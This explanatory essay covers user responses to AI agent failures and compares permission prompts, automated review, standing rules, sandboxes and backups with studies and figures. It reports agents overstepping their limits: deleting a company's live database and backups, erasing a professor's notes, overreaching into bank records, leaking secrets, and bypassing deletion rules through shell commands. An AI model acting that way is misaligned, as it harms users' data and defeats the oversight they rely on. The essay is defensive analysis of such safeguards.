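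| Case | Was the threat real? | Was a simple remedy at hand? | Did people turn to something riskier? | How long did the change last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying after September 11 | Yes, but small for any one flight | Only staying off planes | Yes, those who drove instead | About a year |
| MMR vaccine | No | None needed | Yes, unvaccinated children could catch measles | Ten years from the low point to recovery |
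| Facebook | Yes | Partly, through privacy settings | Not measured | Not measured |
| Wikipedia | Surveillance was real, but the danger to a reader was unclear | No | Not measured | At least 14 months |
| Zoom | Yes | Yes | Not measured | The new defaults outlasted the scare |

People studied these cases because they were famous, so they cannot show how often a scare changes behaviour. They do suggest that a false alarm can change behaviour as much as a true one. The MMR claim was the only one of the five with no real threat behind it, and the response to it was one of the largest and longest. If behaviour doesn't indicate whether a threat is real, many people uninstalling an agent would be weak evidence of how dangerous it was.

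The worst outcomes came when people rejected the whole product and the alternative was more dangerous. Gigerenzer cites an estimate that driving 12 miles carries about the same risk of death as a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles. A frightened passenger could only take the flight or not, because she couldn't make it safer, whereas a Zoom host could keep holding meetings while locking them to keep intruders out.

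Someone who uses an agent is usually in a position closer to the Zoom host's, because she can restrict the agent without giving it up. After reading about a deleted inbox, she can let the agent read and label her mail but not delete it, or give it a copy of one folder instead of the whole computer. She keeps most of the benefit and has less reason to look for a substitute. Some products don't offer these limits, though, and she can use them only if she knows they exist. A newcomer who sees only "use it" or "uninstall it" faces much the same all-or-nothing choice as the passenger.

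Doing the work by hand is also a much safer alternative than driving was, even if she sometimes deletes the wrong message. Switching to another agent with less bad publicity could leave her worse off, because that agent may be less well known rather than better protected.

The harm from an agent's mistake can also often be undone, unlike a road death or severe measles. A user can often recover trashed mail, but nobody can recall an email that a client has read, and money sent to a fraudster may be gone for good. A user therefore risks less by experimenting with an agent that labels mail or drafts replies, and has more reason to be strict about one that sends mail or makes payments. Orben quotes a similar rule from the technology scholar David Collingridge, who wrote in 1980 that societies should favour technologies that are "highly flexible, insensitive to error, and easy to correct".

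Earlier scares are a weaker guide to how large or lasting a reaction to expect. Terrorism and fears for a child's health provoke far more dread than a lost inbox, so a story about an agent will probably change fewer people's behaviour. How long a change lasts may depend on how often people make the decision. Travellers choose whether to fly or drive on every trip, and the increase in fatal road crashes after September 11 ended within about a year. Parents decide on a vaccination only once or twice, and a missed dose stays missed until someone acts. A scare may therefore affect standing rules for agents, which stay in place until someone changes them, for longer than it affects answers to permission prompts, which people decide each time.

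A lasting rule is useful if it protects the user, but agents change faster than planes or vaccines. Someone who uninstalled OpenClaw because it ignored "STOP OPENCLAW" may never hear that the developers made the phrase work within days.

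## Do the restrictions people choose make them safer?

The obvious lesson of Yue's story is that an agent should ask before it acts, and a worried user can turn permission prompts back on in a minute. But the prompts protect users only if they spot a dangerous request among the harmless ones and refuse it. In two experiments from August 2026, people often approved dangerous requests.

### One dangerous command in a long session

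For an experiment Anthropic published that month, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work on code in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of its real text. Approving it did no harm, because the command never ran.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated review blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

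| | Automated review blocked it | Automated review allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Reading every prompt as well as running automated review would have stopped few additional commands in this experiment. The testers' refusals would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Approval fatigue explains part of the testers' poor result. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may reflect a difference in who reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly get there sooner. But testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands even early in a session, so shorter sessions would not have prevented most of the mistakes.

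Independent evidence suggests a similar decline in real work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing code changes written by agents had an approval rate 14.5 percentage points higher in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. The changes had not become smaller, and approval of human-written code fell over the same period. The reviewers may have learned which changes they could trust, so the rise does not prove that they stopped reading.

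### How far to trust the company's figures

The testers had little reason to care about the files, so someone who approved a deletion in a vendor's test environment might well refuse it on her own laptop. But the testers were professionals, and people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often an ordinary user would catch a dangerous command at home, and it could be too high or too low.

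The 89% also depends on the commands being clearly dangerous. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested an earlier version of the same automated review on deliberately ambiguous tasks. It missed significantly more than Anthropic had reported, particularly when the agent did damage by editing files, which that version allowed without review inside the agent's project. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it could treat a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite the work's history.

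Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from customers who had agreed to this use of their data. It had an AI model grade how much harm the agent did and whether the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting records from a company's live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those under automated review.

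These sessions involved real work, but users chose their own setting, and those who chose automated review may have worked on safer tasks. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose six of every 1,000 sessions in each setting cause serious harm. If the systems flag 100 of 1,000 manual sessions and 250 of 1,000 automated ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates are 6% and 2.4%, although the two settings are equally dangerous.

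Anthropic also has a commercial reason to favour automated review, which it presents as a way to let newer models work for hours on large tasks without waiting for approval. However, the company stopped charging most Claude Code customers for the review itself, and it still recommends that people check the agent's actions themselves before important changes to live systems. Willison, who has no stake in the product, accepts that automated review is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that the review stops prompt injection.

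### Standing rules that say "ask"

Yan's 113 participants were much closer to ordinary users. They lived in the United States, and none worked in the software industry. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions involving an inbox, a trip to the airport and some plans for afterwards. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass.

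One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, an AI model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the user. A third group began by setting Yan's four standing rules (on spending, sending, deleting and private information) to "allow", "ask" or "never".

| | Approved each action | Automated review | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
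| Permission prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment for the action and the order in which people saw it, the group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

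The rules did little because most of them left the decision to the user at the prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, users approved 133 at the prompt, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

It is unclear why these participants approved so much. Those who objected most strongly had often written "never", so the prompts went to people who minded less. This selection raises the approval rate at the prompts, but it cannot explain why the group blocked less overall, because the 39.6% figure includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Perhaps people who had already written rules felt they no longer needed to be careful.

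A "never" rule for private information would have stopped every attempt to read messages or bank records without blocking any necessary actions. Only 10 of 35 people chose it, and 23 chose "ask". They could not know beforehand which actions would be necessary, and "never" rules in other categories blocked 11 necessary actions. Some people also changed their minds. During the task, people were prompted about 56 overreach actions that they had said "never" to beforehand, and they approved 24 of them.

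All three groups felt about equally in control, including the one with the weakest protection. A user who tightens her settings after a frightening story may therefore feel safer without being safer. Michael and Roesner describe a similar problem in commercial agents, where frequent prompts make users appear to have more control than they do.

The day was simulated, so no real money or messages were at stake. The four broad categories may also have pushed people towards "ask" because nothing more specific was available. Yan recruited extra people for the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended. Without them, the gap is similar, at 25 points, but the group has only 16 people.

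### Why people did better in one study than in the other

People who were asked to approve each action blocked about 60% of the overreach in Yan's study, while Anthropic's testers refused about 14% of the dangerous commands. The wording of the prompts probably accounts for much of the gap. Yan's participants read descriptions such as "Read your private messages", whereas a coding agent shows the command itself, which can make its effect hard to see. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, give the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but can run any code someone has put in the file. Yan's participants also saw only 18 actions, so they had less time to get bored, and seven of those were overreach, which gave them more reason to stay suspicious.

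The studies also counted different things as mistakes. Yan's counted any action nobody had asked for as overreach, even if it was harmless. Thirty of the 34 people who reviewed each action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many of them presumably welcomed. Excluding that call, the group blocked about 68% of the overreach. Anthropic's study used dangerous commands, which people would not have welcomed in the same way.

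Automated review looks much weaker in Yan's study because the AI model referred all seven overreach actions to the user instead of blocking them. The 53.9% therefore measures how often people refused. Claude Code's automated review usually blocks a risky action without asking. If the model in Yan's study had done the same, it would have blocked all seven overreach actions, but also three necessary ones, including the ride to the airport.

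### What a dangerous deletion costs

Suppose that an agent attempts one dangerous deletion a month, and that each one that succeeds costs its user 40 hours of work. Both figures are assumptions, and the first is much higher than most people would face. The user's expected loss is:

hours lost per month = deletions attempted × share that succeed × hours lost each time

If manual approval stops 13.6% of the deletions, 86.4% succeed, and the user loses 1 × 0.864 × 40 = 34.6 hours a month. Suppose also that a backup reduces the loss from each deletion to one hour, the time it takes to restore the files.

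| Protection | Share that succeed | Hours lost each time | Expected loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full auto-approve, no backup | 100% | 40 | 40 hours |
| Manual approval, no backup | 86.4% | 40 | 34.6 hours |
| Automated review, no backup | 11% | 40 | 4.4 hours |
| Full auto-approve with a backup | 100% | 1 | 1 hour |
| Manual approval with a backup | 86.4% | 1 | 0.9 hours |
| Automated review with a backup | 11% | 1 | 0.1 hours |

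Someone who approves everything but has a good backup loses less than someone who relies on automated review and has no backup. Even if people were much better at reading approval prompts, the backup would still matter more than the prompts. If people stopped 60% of dangerous deletions, about the same share of overreach that Yan's participants stopped, they would still lose 16 hours a month without a backup.

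Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each prompt, which adds up to 2.2 hours a month at an assumed 50 prompts a day for 20 working days. The prompts are worth reading if the user has no backup, because they save 5.4 hours, but with a backup they save only about eight minutes. A user who reacts to a story about deleted files by choosing to approve each action herself therefore does more work for less protection than if she had backed up her files.

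The calculation assumes that the agent cannot reach the backup. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, along with the backups stored beside it. The company eventually recovered its data. In November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, reports that he got them back only because Dropbox kept earlier versions where Claude could not touch them. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* mentioned the deletion and the agent's apology, but not the earlier versions.

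Many people have no copy of their files to restore. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, mostly from software developers. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was permanent, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% was easy to undo. People are more likely to report a disaster than a file they restored in a minute, so the true share of permanent losses is probably lower.

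### Leaks and payments

A backup restores data the user has lost, but it cannot undo sending something to someone else. If an agent sends a client list to a stranger, restoring a backup does not remove the stranger's copy. If the monthly failure in the example were a leak that took 40 hours to deal with, manual approval would take 34.6 hours with or without a backup. A backup also would not help with a payment that the bank will not reverse.

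Leaked passwords, keys and other secrets made up 17% of the cases of actual or demonstrated harm that Zhong and colleagues analysed. In 8% of the cases where they could tell whether the affected user noticed, the user never did, typically because the leak gave no visible sign. "Never" rules and spending caps are most useful in such cases, because the protection has to work before the agent acts. Automated review can also help. Anthropic reported in March that an early version missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to send data out.

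### Sandboxes and narrow access

Limiting an agent's access, for example by giving it a mail connection that cannot delete messages, works even when nobody is watching the agent. Willison wants to find ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, because the most advanced models have proved so good at getting through firewalls.

To work, a restriction has to cover every way the agent could get the same result. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, a rule applied to the agent's own file tools but not to the general commands it could also run. A user who had set deletion to "never" would reasonably have thought her files were safe, but the agent could still delete them by running a command.

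A sandbox closes most of these routes, but the agent can still damage or leak the files it is working on, because those have to be inside the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found that some sandboxes also blocked ordinary tests and builds, and the software then offered to rerun the command without protection. After repeated offers, some people turned the sandbox off. One user of another coding agent disabled its delete protection so that it could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

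Zhong and colleagues propose making mistakes reversible instead. Their experimental file system, YoloFS, holds back all of an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and prompts the user beforehand only about sensitive files. In eight of 11 test tasks with hidden damage, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. YoloFS is research software for Linux, so few newcomers could install it, but the version history that rescued Baude's notes gives some of the same protection.

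### Watching and stopping

Many experienced users watch the agent as it works. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of practitioners said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary. Stepping in helps only if they notice the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. When the faulty code passed the automatic checks, participants found and fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the failures for which they rated their confidence, the rating was 4 or 5 out of 5.

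The same experiment hints that a scare keeps people alert only briefly. In some tasks, the agent's code openly failed the checks. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in the task right after such a failure, but only one of 11 when an uneventful task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. On average, people did no better after an open failure than before one. If the effect of watching one's own agent fail fades after one uneventful task, reading on social media about a stranger's agent failing is unlikely to keep a user watchful for weeks.

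Watching is also harder when an agent works quickly. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined people supervising agents that operate websites, including some with manipulative designs. Supervision helped, mostly because people ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. But eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missed actions because the screen changed so fast.

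Even an alert user with a working stop command may be too late. The agent at PocketOS did its damage in nine seconds. Fadilpašić reported that another agent, which followed folder pointers out of its test copy, deleted 48,000 working files in just over 100 seconds. A stop command is more useful against slow failures, such as an agent that repeats a useless step all night, if someone is awake to notice.

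### Removing the agent

Uninstalling an agent stops it from doing anything more on that computer, but the keys it used may remain valid unless the user cancels them too. A user who then tries a different product may leave those keys where the new agent can find them. The PocketOS agent deleted the database with an access token it had found while working on another task. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, the company had not realised that the token allowed deletions, although the story rests partly on the agent's own account.

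People who give up an agent also lose whatever help it gave them. Salerno and colleagues cite a Microsoft field study in which developers completed more code changes after adopting coding agents, but also an experiment in which the AI tools of early 2025 slowed experienced developers down. Both studies looked at software development, so they provide little evidence about how much an agent helps someone sort her inbox.

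If an agent saves her five hours a month (another assumed figure), she gives up that time by uninstalling it. In the deletion example, uninstalling is worthwhile if her only protection is manual approval, which leaves an expected loss of 34.6 hours, but not if she has a backup, which brings the expected loss below an hour. Someone whose agent would handle other people's medical records faces losses that no backup can undo, so giving up five hours a month may be reasonable for her.
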